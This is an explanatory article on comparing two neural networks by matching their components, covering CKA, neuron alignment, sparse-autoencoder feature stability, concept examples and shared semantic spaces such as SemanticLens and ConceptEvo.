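# Comparing two neural networks by matching their components in a semantic space

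## Why compare networks component by component

Component-level comparison is a family of methods for identifying what two neural networks have in common and where they differ. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Two networks with the same test score can work quite differently inside. Component-level methods split each network into small parts, identify the kind of input each part responds to, and search for matching parts in the two networks. The result is a list of concepts that both networks respond to or that only one does. For example, both might have a part that responds to dogs' snouts, while only one has a part that responds to watermarks.

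Such a list can explain differences that test scores don't show. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) point out in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* that two forms of pretraining can reach similar accuracy on some datasets and still transfer poorly to others. But an entry on the list may result from the inputs the researcher used, the model used to judge which parts mean the same thing, or the rule for what counts as a counterpart, rather than from the networks themselves.

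A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs one number, called its activation for that input. Many image networks apply the same weights across the whole image, which produces a map of activations that researchers treat as one unit, called a channel. The word *component* covers neurons, channels, and directions in a layer's activations that involve many neurons.

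To compare two layers, researchers run the same inputs, called the probe dataset, through both networks. With $n$ inputs and $p$ neurons, the activations of one layer form a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Each column holds one neuron's outputs over the probe dataset, and each row holds the layer's output for one input. That row is the layer's embedding of the input, a point in $p$-dimensional space that lies close to the points for inputs that the layer represents similarly. The second network gives a matrix $Y$ with rows for the same $n$ inputs and possibly a different number of columns.

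### One score for a whole layer

The older measures reduce $X$ and $Y$ to a single number. Representational similarity analysis, which came from neuroscience, computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and then rank-correlates the two sets of distances. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses this definition. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of neurons in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It repeats this for further sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, then averages the correlations.

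Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, became a standard choice after Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for this purpose. In its linear form, after subtracting the mean of each column, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means: square every entry of the matrix, add them up, take the square root. The matrix $Y^{\top}X$ has one entry for each pairing of a neuron in one network with a neuron in the other, and that entry is their covariance times a constant. So the numerator adds up squared covariances over all pairs of neurons, and the denominator rescales the sum to lie between 0 and 1. The same numerator comes out if one starts from the inputs instead, measures how similar each network makes every pair of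 inputs, and multiplies the two sets of similarities together. CKA is high when the two layers arrange the inputs in the same way.

Rotating a layer's activations, or scaling them all by the same factor, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they proved that a measure that no invertible linear transformation changes, such as CCA, cannot distinguish between layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs (provided the inputs give linearly independent rows). They also trained ten convolutional networks of identical design from different random starting weights, and for each layer of one network looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the one at the same depth. The most similar layer according to linear CKA was the right one 99.3% of the time. For CCA and its variants,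 the figure was between 1.4% and 15.1%, compared with roughly 10% for guessing among about ten layers.

CKA works well for finding which layers correspond, but it has known faults as a measurement. According to the review of earlier work in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026), it is sensitive to the ratio of neurons to inputs and can show spurious similarity. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, note that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning that no formula applied to a sample gives the right value on average, and they propose a related distance that has one. CKA also doesn't necessarily show whether one network could use the other's activations. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, used a fitted linear map to join the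 early layers of one network to the late layers of another, and found hybrids that performed well but had different CKA values.

Work on global measures continues. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, November 2026) showed that a model can predict CKA and four other scores from the architecture and trained weights alone. The model, PARIS, turns the computation leading up to a layer into a graph and learns from pairs of these graphs with measured scores. It can then predict scores for networks it wasn't trained on, without running any probe data through them. It compares a pair of layers about 37 times faster, but it must first be trained on a whole population of networks, so it suits repeated searches better than a single comparison. It still gives only one number per criterion for each pair of layers.

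### Two neurons and a rotation

A small example shows what such a number leaves out. Let network A have two neurons, $a_1$ and $a_2$, whose activations over the probe dataset have mean 0 and variance 1 and do not correlate with each other. Let network B also have two neurons, which hold the sum and the difference of A's:

$$b_1=\frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad b_2=\frac{a_1-a_2}{\sqrt2}$$

Both $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ equal $n$ times the identity matrix, and each has norm $\sqrt2\,n$, so the denominator of linear CKA is $2n^2$. The four entries of $Y^{\top}X$ all have size $n/\sqrt2$, so the numerator, which is the sum of their squares, is also $2n^2$, and linear CKA is exactly 1.

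If we compare the neurons one by one, the correlation between $a_1$ and $b_1$ is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. The other three pairs have correlations of the same size, though the one between $a_2$ and $b_2$ is negative. A researcher who required a correlation of 0.8 would conclude that the two networks share nothing. With a threshold of 0.7, $b_1$ would match both of A's neurons equally well. Yet B's activations determine A's exactly; for example, $a_1=(b_1+b_2)/\sqrt2$.

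CKA is 1 here, the same as for an exact copy of A, and intermediate scores are no easier to interpret. Suppose B keeps $a_1$ but replaces $a_2$ with a neuron of equal variance that is unrelated to anything in A. B has then kept one concept whole and lost the other, and CKA is 0.5. CKA is also 0.5 if each of B's neurons is an equal mixture of one of A's neurons and some unrelated signal, which blurs both concepts.

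CKA is least sensitive to rare concepts, because it weights each direction by the variance it explains. If we add a third neuron to A that fires so rarely that its variance is only 0.1, and B copies $a_1$ and $a_2$ perfectly but has an unrelated third neuron, CKA is still 0.995, even though B lacks the third concept entirely. If that neuron responded to watermarks, its absence from B might be the one difference worth knowing about.

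The example is also a problem for comparing networks component by component. B's activations form the same cloud of points as A's, rotated by 45 degrees with one axis flipped, and each neuron's activation is a point's coordinate along one axis. If $a_1$ responds to wheels and $a_2$ to fur, then $b_1$ responds to both, which makes it *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. B can still produce the same output as A, because its next layer can undo the rotation with suitable weights. If we match neurons, whether we call one "shared" or "unique" therefore depends on the axes, and the result is of little use if training leaves the axes arbitrary.

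### How far real neurons line up

In one of the first such studies, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The four networks' accuracies ended within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The researchers then matched each neuron or channel in one network to the unit in the same layer of another whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the best correlations were close to 1 and the worst were about 0.3. Some features had near-perfect counterparts, while others had none, at least not in a single neuron of the other network. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks learn common low-dimensional subspaces but use different basis vectors within them, as A and B do above.

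In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared networks by counting the distinct human concepts that each network's channels detected. They assembled images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel, as well as whole scenes. For each channel, they took the places where its activation reached the top 0.5% and measured how much those places overlapped with each labelled concept. A channel with enough overlap counted as a detector of that concept. They acknowledged that a channel responding to a concept absent from the labels scores badly even if its behaviour is clear.

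In one experiment, researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of a layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The number of distinct concept detectors fell by 80%, although the rotated layer kept exactly the same discriminative power. Training had evidently aligned many recognisable concepts with single channels, which a random choice of axes would not have done.

Language models show a weaker version of the same effect. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models from six families. They matched each unit of one model to its most correlated unit in another on part of a set of 627 sentences, then measured the correlation on the rest. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This gap of about 8% is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs they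 tested. It is much smaller than Bau and colleagues' 80%, perhaps partly because a count of detectors above a threshold can fall sharply when the underlying alignment only weakens. The best rotation de Varda and colleagues could find did better than the models' own axes in nearly every comparison, so they call the axes partially canonical. They add that the usual form of representational similarity analysis cannot detect this part of the agreement between models, because rotation does not change its results.

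In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted pairs of neurons that are each other's closest match across independently trained models. The language models had up to 30 billion parameters and the vision models up to 5 billion. The count grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so the matched share falls to about 40% of what it was. The matched neurons also became more selective with scale. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no trend, so the matching procedure itself is unlikely to have created the pattern.

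Single neurons are reasonable things to compare, but comparing only them misses a good deal, and probably more in larger networks. If a neuron has no match in the other network, that network may lack what the neuron represents, or may spread it over many neurons.

### From neurons to concepts

Methods from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid this problem by comparing concepts, regardless of which neurons carry them. Kondapaneni and colleagues decompose each network's activations into a small number of concepts and measure how well all the other network's neurons together predict the strength of each concept. Rotation does not affect this test. In the two-neuron example, B's neurons jointly predict $a_1$ without error. SemanticLens (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*) instead gives each component a position in a space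 of meanings supplied by a separate model, as the earlier ConceptEvo did.

These methods do not all establish the same property. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two that others had both called "alignment". Translation means that a mapping through the concepts turns one network's activations into the other's, while concept consistency means that the concepts themselves match one to one. If we take neurons as the concepts, networks A and B satisfy a simple form of translation perfectly but fail concept consistency. In the paper's experiments, training for one property did not reliably produce the other.

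Most concept-level comparisons borrow one or more pretrained tools. CLIP is the most common source of a semantic space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built it by training an image encoder and a text encoder on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the $N$ true pairs, and lowers it for the $N^2-N$ mismatched pairs. After training, a photograph of a zebra lies near the word "zebra", so researchers can search the space, or label things in it, with ordinary words.

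DINOv2 offers a space learned from images alone. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained it on 142 million selected images. A student network learns to give the same output for one crop of a picture as a teacher network gives for another crop. It also learns to predict what the teacher computes for patches hidden from the student. The researchers argue that captions only approximate what is in a picture and may leave out fine visual detail. Whether two textures that share a name count as the same concept may therefore depend on whether CLIP or DINOv2 supplies the space.

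The sparse autoencoder (SAE) does a different job: it supplies new components when the neurons are poor ones. Given a vector $h$ of $D$ activations, an SAE computes a longer vector $z$ of $K$ numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the original from it:

$$z=f(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

Here $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and training adjusts the matrices and offsets so that $\hat h$ stays close to $h$ while few entries of $z$ are active. This follows the scheme in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), with the simplest choice of decoder. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the layer, called a feature, and the SAE approximates every activation vector as a sum of a few features. The method is motivated by superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap. *Sparse Autoencoders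 Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE features were easier to interpret, and less often polysemantic, than features from comparable methods.

An SAE might recover wheels and fur in the two-neuron example. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are each zero on most inputs, they seldom fire together, so the points in B's activation space lie mainly along two diagonal lines, which an SAE can find. If the two activations follow a bell curve, the points form a round cloud, and no method that uses only the activations could identify which axes A had used.

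### The procedure in outline

For a full comparison, the researcher first chooses which components to compare in each network, whether neurons, channels or SAE features. The researcher then runs a probe dataset through both networks and keeps the inputs, or crops of inputs, that activate each component most strongly. These are the component's *concept examples*. A *foundation model* (here, a separate pretrained model such as CLIP or DINOv2) turns the examples into vectors. Their average is the component's *semantic embedding*, its position in a *semantic space* where items of similar meaning lie close together. The researcher then looks for each component's closest counterpart in the other network. Under a stated matching rule and threshold, a component with a counterpart carries a *shared concept* and one without carries a *unique concept*. Finally, the researcher tests whether matched components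 fire on the same inputs and play the same part in their networks, and whether the scores beat a *null baseline*, the score the same procedure gives when no real correspondence exists.

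## Choosing components and collecting the inputs that activate them

The first two steps, choosing the components and collecting their concept examples, can each make a concept look unique to one network even when both networks have it.

### Neurons, factors or dictionary features

Using neurons and channels as components requires no extra training, and anyone who repeats the analysis on the same network gets the same components. Dreyer and colleagues use them throughout, although SemanticLens also accepts directions found by other methods. But many neurons are polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues found more of these in narrow networks such as ResNet18, a small convolutional image classifier. They also found that neurons were less clear in vision transformers, which cut an image into tiles and process the tiles as a sequence. Many transformers don't apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative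 numbers with zero, and they argue that this lets one neuron carry several signals at once. So if we compare a ResNet with a vision transformer neuron by neuron, some of the transformer's concepts may seem missing only because its neurons mix them.

Kondapaneni and colleagues get their concepts by matrix factorisation. They collect the images that a network assigns to one class, cut evenly spaced patches from them, and record a layer's activations for the patches in a matrix $A$. They then approximate it as

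$$A\approx UW$$

where each of the $k$ rows of $W$ is a direction in the layer, and each column of $U$ gives the strength of one concept in every patch. Because $k$ is small, a person can look at all the concepts for a class. But the concepts depend on that class and those patches, and the researcher has to choose $k$. If it is too small, two concepts may end up sharing a direction.

An SAE finds many thousands of directions and doesn't need a separate fit for each class. The best argument for using SAE features is that they bear little resemblance to neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) trained an SAE with about a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and correlated a random sample of the features with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. Manual inspection of 50 neurons and 50 features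 also found the neurons much harder to interpret, because they were typically polysemantic. Comparing neurons would probably miss most of what this SAE found.

A similar argument for image features is weaker. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared the 16 images that most strongly activated each of about 12,000 features. Only 16,000 of some 75 million pairs of features, or one in 4,700, shared any images, and the paper concluded that the features capture different concepts. But two sets of 16 images drawn at random from a million would overlap about as rarely, in one case in 3,900. Low overlap shows that the features aren't copies of each other, but not that the images for any one feature have a common theme.

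### SAEs that disagree about the same network

Unlike neurons, SAE features come from a separate training run that starts from random weights. Many different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so a second run may find different ones.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of random seed, the number that fixes the random choices, but tested only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared individual features and found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

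To compare the two SAEs, they paired the features one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder vectors, which detect a feature, and once with the decoder vectors, which write it back into the activations. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with an SAE of 131,000 features, 30% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

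Training SAEs with different seeds can make identical networks look different. Suppose we train one SAE on a network and another, with a different seed, on an exact copy of it. At the rate found for Pythia, 58% of the features would count as unique to one of the two networks. Matching by meaning, as SemanticLens does, might find some counterparts that matching by direction misses. Paulo and Belrose found that an unshared feature usually had little in common with its assigned partner, but they matched features by direction, so another feature may have been closer in meaning.

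Some of the unshared features are easy to interpret, so they don't look like noise. One of them fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it fired. In a comparison of two models, this feature could easily be mistaken for legal knowledge that only one model had.

A much larger study gives a more encouraging picture. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each feature $i$ in one SAE, they computed how often it reappeared in the other $N=95$:

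$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\,\cos\big(e_i,\,e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $e_i$ is the feature's decoder vector, $e_j^{(k)}$ is the $j$-th decoder vector of the $k$-th other SAE, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average was about 0.75. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

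These figures look far better than 42% or 30%, but the studies aren't directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues tested only the decoder vectors, and their SAEs had half as many features as the Pythia ones. Paulo and Belrose had found that agreement falls as the number of features grows. Both groups tried one-to-one pairing as well as taking the nearest feature, and got nearly the same results with each, so the choice of matching method explains little of the gap.

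Unstable features also seem to matter less. They fired on an average of 0.18% of words and word fragments, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and more often responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or parts of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features fire less often, and this still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did.

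The unstable features aren't random either, since the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for most of the variation among another's. As in the example of the two neurons and the rotation, the SAEs find the same region of the activation space but represent it with different axes. In a test with artificial data, 80 of 100 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. But if a feature seems unique to one network, it is worth checking whether several of the other network's features together span its direction.

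The type of SAE makes a large difference. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for SAEs with about 60 features active at a time. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Type of SAE | How it limits activity | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | penalises the sum of all activations | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
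| HierarchicalTopK | trains one dictionary for several limits at once | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | learns a threshold for each feature | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | keeps only the 64 strongest features | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Within this group, features become less reproducible as reconstruction becomes more faithful. Longer training helps only up to a point. The share of unstable TopK features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK less stable than the L1 type. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that another group found the reverse, and that differences in the number of dead features, which never fire, may explain part of the conflict. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) identifies collapsed features by checking whether a feature's encoder and decoder vectors still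 point in roughly the same direction.

Brzozowski and Chung also tested a proposed fix for unstable features, the archetypal SAE, which requires every feature direction to be a weighted average of representative data points. Its inventors had reported very stable features, but all their runs started from the same data points, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs independent starting points on Pythia 160M and measured the average distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from each feature to the nearest one in the other run. After training, this distance was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

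Shared starting points can also make comparisons across layers or networks misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, began from the same random seed. They think another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depended on this. An average activation far from zero also creates false agreement, because directions that stay close to it all look alike. When Brzozowski and Chung clustered DINOv2's activations, the cluster centres had an average cosine similarity of 0.30, which fell to about zero once they subtracted the mean.

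Constraining the training may be a better solution. *Aligned Training* (2026), by the same two researchers, fixes the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors at 1. This made independently trained SAEs for the model Gemma 2 2B more similar throughout training. Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models, so it is unclear how well the percentages apply to image networks.

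### From probe dataset to concept examples

After choosing the components, the researcher finds out what each one responds to. Dreyer and colleagues use real images, because images generated to excite a neuron often look unlike anything in the training data. They run a test set through the network and record every component's activation for every image. For a channel, they average the activation over all positions to get one number per image. Averaging favours images in which a pattern covers a large area, whereas taking the maximum would favour images with a single strong spot. The choice made little difference to how well they could label neurons in their tests. With their preferred foundation model, averaging scored 0.542 and the maximum 0.537, on a scale from 0 to 1.

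They then rank the images and keep the top $m$. The concept examples of component $k$ are

$$\mathcal E_k=\{\mathrm{crop}(x):\;x\in\mathrm{top}_m(k,\mathcal D)\}$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the probe dataset. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they usually set $m$ to 30, enough for the average of the examples' embeddings to settle. For a skin-lesion dataset they reduced it to 20, because its test set has only 2,533 images, against 50,000 for ImageNet. Even so, the 20 images are 0.8% of the test set, while 30 ImageNet images are 0.06%, so the skin-lesion examples reach much further down the ranking. The researchers checked that this was acceptable: on average, the 20th image still produced more than 40% of the component's highest activation.

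The last step is to crop each image to the part that activates the component. A photograph that excites a dog-snout channel also contains a dog, a lawn and perhaps a child, and a foundation model would encode all of them. Dreyer and colleagues therefore use concept relevance propagation, which traces a component's activation back layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs that contributed, until every pixel has a share. They blur the resulting heatmap slightly and crop the image to the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel above 1% of the maximum. In the figures they also darken the less relevant pixels inside the crop, but not in the images they give the foundation model, because it may not have been trained on darkened ones.

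Without cropping, a component for noses and one for eyes would have nearly the same examples, since most faces show both. Some evidence suggests that cropping helps. SemanticLens labelled neurons better than CLIP-Dissect, which uses whole images, on four of five networks when the labels were mostly object parts. The researchers suggest cropping as a possible reason. However, the margins were only 0.02 to 0.05, with standard errors of about 0.02, and the two methods also differ in other ways.

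The heatmap for a channel explains only the position with the highest activation, but images are ranked by the channel's average activation over all positions. If a channel responds to a texture that fills the image, the crop may show only a small piece of it.

Concept relevance propagation wasn't available for vision transformers, so Dreyer and colleagues instead take the component's activation on each tile, enlarge this coarse grid to the size of the image, and use it as the heatmap. A 224-pixel image with 16-pixel tiles gives a grid of only 14 by 14. The heatmap also shows where the activation occurs, not which pixels caused it, and the two can be far apart because transformers pass information between tiles. In a comparison of a ResNet with a transformer, some of the difference in the concept examples may come from the two ways of cropping.

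In the transformers that Dreyer and colleagues studied, no ReLU precedes the last layer, so a component can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two extremes may stand for different concepts. They split each component into two halves, assigning the images with the highest activations to one and those with the lowest to the other. This doubles the number of components, which affects any statistic that measures the share of components with a counterpart. If a component's negative side has no clear meaning, the negative half will still receive 30 images and may then appear as a unique concept.

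Kondapaneni and colleagues avoid heatmaps by cutting the images into patches and running every patch through both networks. The networks were trained on cropped images, so the patches resemble their training inputs. This method treats both architectures alike, but it cuts patches without regard to the image's contents, so a cut can split the relevant object.

### What the strongest examples leave out

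A component's top 30 images out of 50,000 don't show how it behaves on the other 49,970. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that two concepts can have the same top images while their strengths on the remaining images are uncorrelated. Suppose two components both reach five standard deviations above their mean on the same 30 images and vary independently on all the others. Their top 30 images are identical, so a method that uses only those images will probably match the components, even though their correlation over the whole dataset is about 0.015.

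For concepts that match poorly, Kondapaneni and colleagues show the patches where the strength predicted from the other network is much too high or much too low, excluding the concept's own top ten patches. These show what one network groups with the concept and what it leaves out, which the strongest examples cannot show.

Lower activations can also carry a different meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examines neurons in language models that respond to news topics. One neuron fired most for science and technology. A story about genetically altered mice that could run for hours fell near the lower edge of its range for that topic, close to where sports stories begin. Suppressing only the range of activations tied to a topic removed that topic about as well as suppressing the whole neuron, with less damage to related topics and to the model's general fluency. The same was true of SAE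 features, so the paper concludes that they are not strictly monosemantic either. Collecting only the inputs that activate a neuron or SAE feature most strongly would miss these other meanings.

### When the probe dataset changes

The best-known warning about probe data is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). It found that a single neuron in BERT, a 2018 language model, could seem to encode one simple concept on one dataset and something else on another. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the study found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. BERT's activations also grouped sentences by the dataset they came from. The sentences that most activate a neuron may therefore share a theme because they come from the same part of one dataset, even if the neuron doesn't respond to that theme in particular.

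Mixing sources helps somewhat. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew text from The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two of them. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text. Running the same inputs through both networks doesn't solve the problem either. If one theme dominates a dataset, the strongest examples for unrelated components in the two networks may share that theme, making the components appear to represent the same concept.

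A comparison cannot find a concept that is absent from the probe dataset. The ranking always returns $m$ images, so a component that responds to a missing concept still gets a semantic embedding, which describes whatever those images happen to contain. Rare concepts cause a similar problem: with $m = 30$, if only 10 images in the dataset contain the concept a component responds to, at least 20 of its examples show something else.

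The choice of inputs affects claims about what a network has not learned. Dreyer and colleagues found no neuron for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford in a ResNet50, and suggested that the network might benefit from more training data. They may be right, but the ImageNet test set averages only 50 images per class. If few of the oxen in it belong to those breeds, a network that had learned both breeds well would give the same result.

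### Checks before any matching

The researchers who found the BERT result recommend using more than one dataset. For a comparison, this means collecting concept examples for both networks again from a second dataset, and treating a concept as unique to one network only if it lacks a counterpart both times. The second dataset should be of a different kind, because more photographs from the same websites would have the same gaps.

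A researcher can also draw examples from the middle of each component's activation range and embed them separately. If these are far from the strongest examples in the semantic space, the component's apparent concept describes only its strongest activations, and a match based on that concept covers only part of what the component does.

For SAE features, the most useful check is to train several SAEs on each network from independent starting weights and compare the SAEs for the same network before comparing networks. If 58% of the features have no counterpart in another SAE for the same network, we learn almost nothing about the two networks from finding that 60% have none in a different network. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained three SAEs for each of its networks, which solve equations from physics, and the average cosine similarity between matched features was only about 0.35. But its measure of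 how localised the causal effects were stayed stable when the networks were retrained, so some conclusions can hold even when individual features aren't reproducible.

Repeated training also exposes features that look sensible but are meaningless. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

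The same group pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as the originals. They would be a sounder basis for comparing networks than an SAE from a single run. However, unstable features fire less often on average, so filtering for stability may also remove a rare but real concept that only one of the networks has learned.

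## Placing the components of both networks in one semantic space

SemanticLens gives each component $k$ a semantic embedding $\vartheta_k$, the average of the vectors that the foundation model $\mathcal F$ produces for the component's concept examples $\mathcal E_k$:

$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E_k|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal E_k}\mathcal F(x)$$

The same foundation model embeds the components of both networks, so their embeddings lie in one space even if the networks differ in architecture or width. The cosine similarity between two embeddings measures how close the components are in meaning. Averaging the embeddings of a component's examples cancels out much of what varies between them, such as the background. In a user study by Dreyer and colleagues, the similarity between two averages agreed better with people's judgements than similarities between individual examples did.

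The formula works with any source of image vectors, but the source affects which concepts can look alike.

### A space learned from one network

ConceptEvo, an earlier method, learns its space from a trained network. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to follow concepts as they form during training, which requires comparing a network with earlier versions of itself and with other networks. Older methods built a separate map for each epoch (one pass through the training data). These maps flipped, rotated and shifted between epochs, so researchers could not use a neuron's position in one map to predict its position in the next.

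ConceptEvo starts from a well-trained base network, such as the image classifier VGG19. For each neuron, it collects the ten images that produce the highest peak activation. It then samples pairs of neurons that have an image in common, so neurons with many common images are paired more often. Every neuron gets a random vector of 30 numbers, and training adjusts the vectors to increase the following sum for each pair $(n,m)$:

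$$\log\sigma(v_n\cdot v_m)+\sum_{r}\log\big(1-\sigma(v_n\cdot v_r)\big)+\sum_{r}\log\big(1-\sigma(v_m\cdot v_r)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and each sum runs over three neurons drawn at random. The first term pulls the paired neurons together, and the sums push each of them away from the random neurons. A polysemantic neuron that shares images with two different groups ends up between those groups.

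This space does not yet contain neurons from other networks, so ConceptEvo uses images to place them there. It learns a vector for each image such that the average over a base neuron's ten images is close to that neuron's own vector. A neuron from another network, or from an earlier epoch, then gets the average of the vectors of its own top images. SemanticLens places neurons in the same way, but ConceptEvo's image vectors come from the base network's behaviour. This step takes less than an hour for a new network, which is less than one training epoch of ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier.

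An image gets a vector in this way only if it is among the top ten for some base neuron. With a large dataset, two networks may have few top images in common, so Park and colleagues used a random tenth of ImageNet, about 120,000 images. They placed the remaining images indirectly, putting two images close together if they strongly activated the same base neurons.

This design can hide concepts that only the second network has learned. Because the base network lacks such a concept, it positions the concept's images according to whatever else it responds to in them. The concept may then be placed close to an unrelated one and appear shared. Choosing a well-trained base network, as Park and colleagues did, reduces the problem, but using one of the two compared networks as the base still favours that network's concepts.

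To test the space, the researchers recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person completed nine tasks, each showing six neurons represented by nine image patches apiece. ConceptEvo or the researchers had grouped five of the neurons together, and the sixth was random. The participants, who didn't know that one was random, selected the neurons that seemed similar and named the concept. The researchers measured agreement by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.90 for groups from the base network and 0.86 for groups that mixed networks and epochs, so projecting other networks into the space reduced agreement only slightly.

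Participants agreed less when naming the groups. The average sentence similarity was 0.38 between names for the same mixed group, compared with 0.28 across all names and 0.455 for names of hand-picked groups. The study also used random intruders, which are usually easy to spot. The results show that neurons placed together tend to look alike, but not that neurons placed apart represent different concepts, which would be necessary to support a claim of uniqueness.

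Park and colleagues used ConceptEvo to identify failed training runs. They measured how widely a network's neurons spread over a two-dimensional map of the space, using differential entropy, which is higher for a wider spread and can be negative. In a VGG16 that trained normally, entropy rose from 1.10 at the start to 2.09 at epoch 207. They trained another VGG16 with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) five times too high. Its entropy fell from 1.48 to −1.80 between epochs 12 and 13, and almost all neurons in the last convolutional layer came to respond mainly to image backgrounds. Another 40 epochs of training did not repair the damage. An InceptionV3 network, also trained with too high a rate, fell from 1.82 to 1.32 at epoch 70, but both its entropy and its accuracy recovered, with entropy back at 1.80 by epoch 100. They suggest that engineers could use such maps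 to decide whether to stop a run.

They also report that concepts change more slowly in networks that overfit, or memorise the training data. The evidence is mixed. As training accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, neurons in an overfitted VGG16 moved about 40% less than in one that did not overfit, but for ConvNeXt the difference was under 5%.

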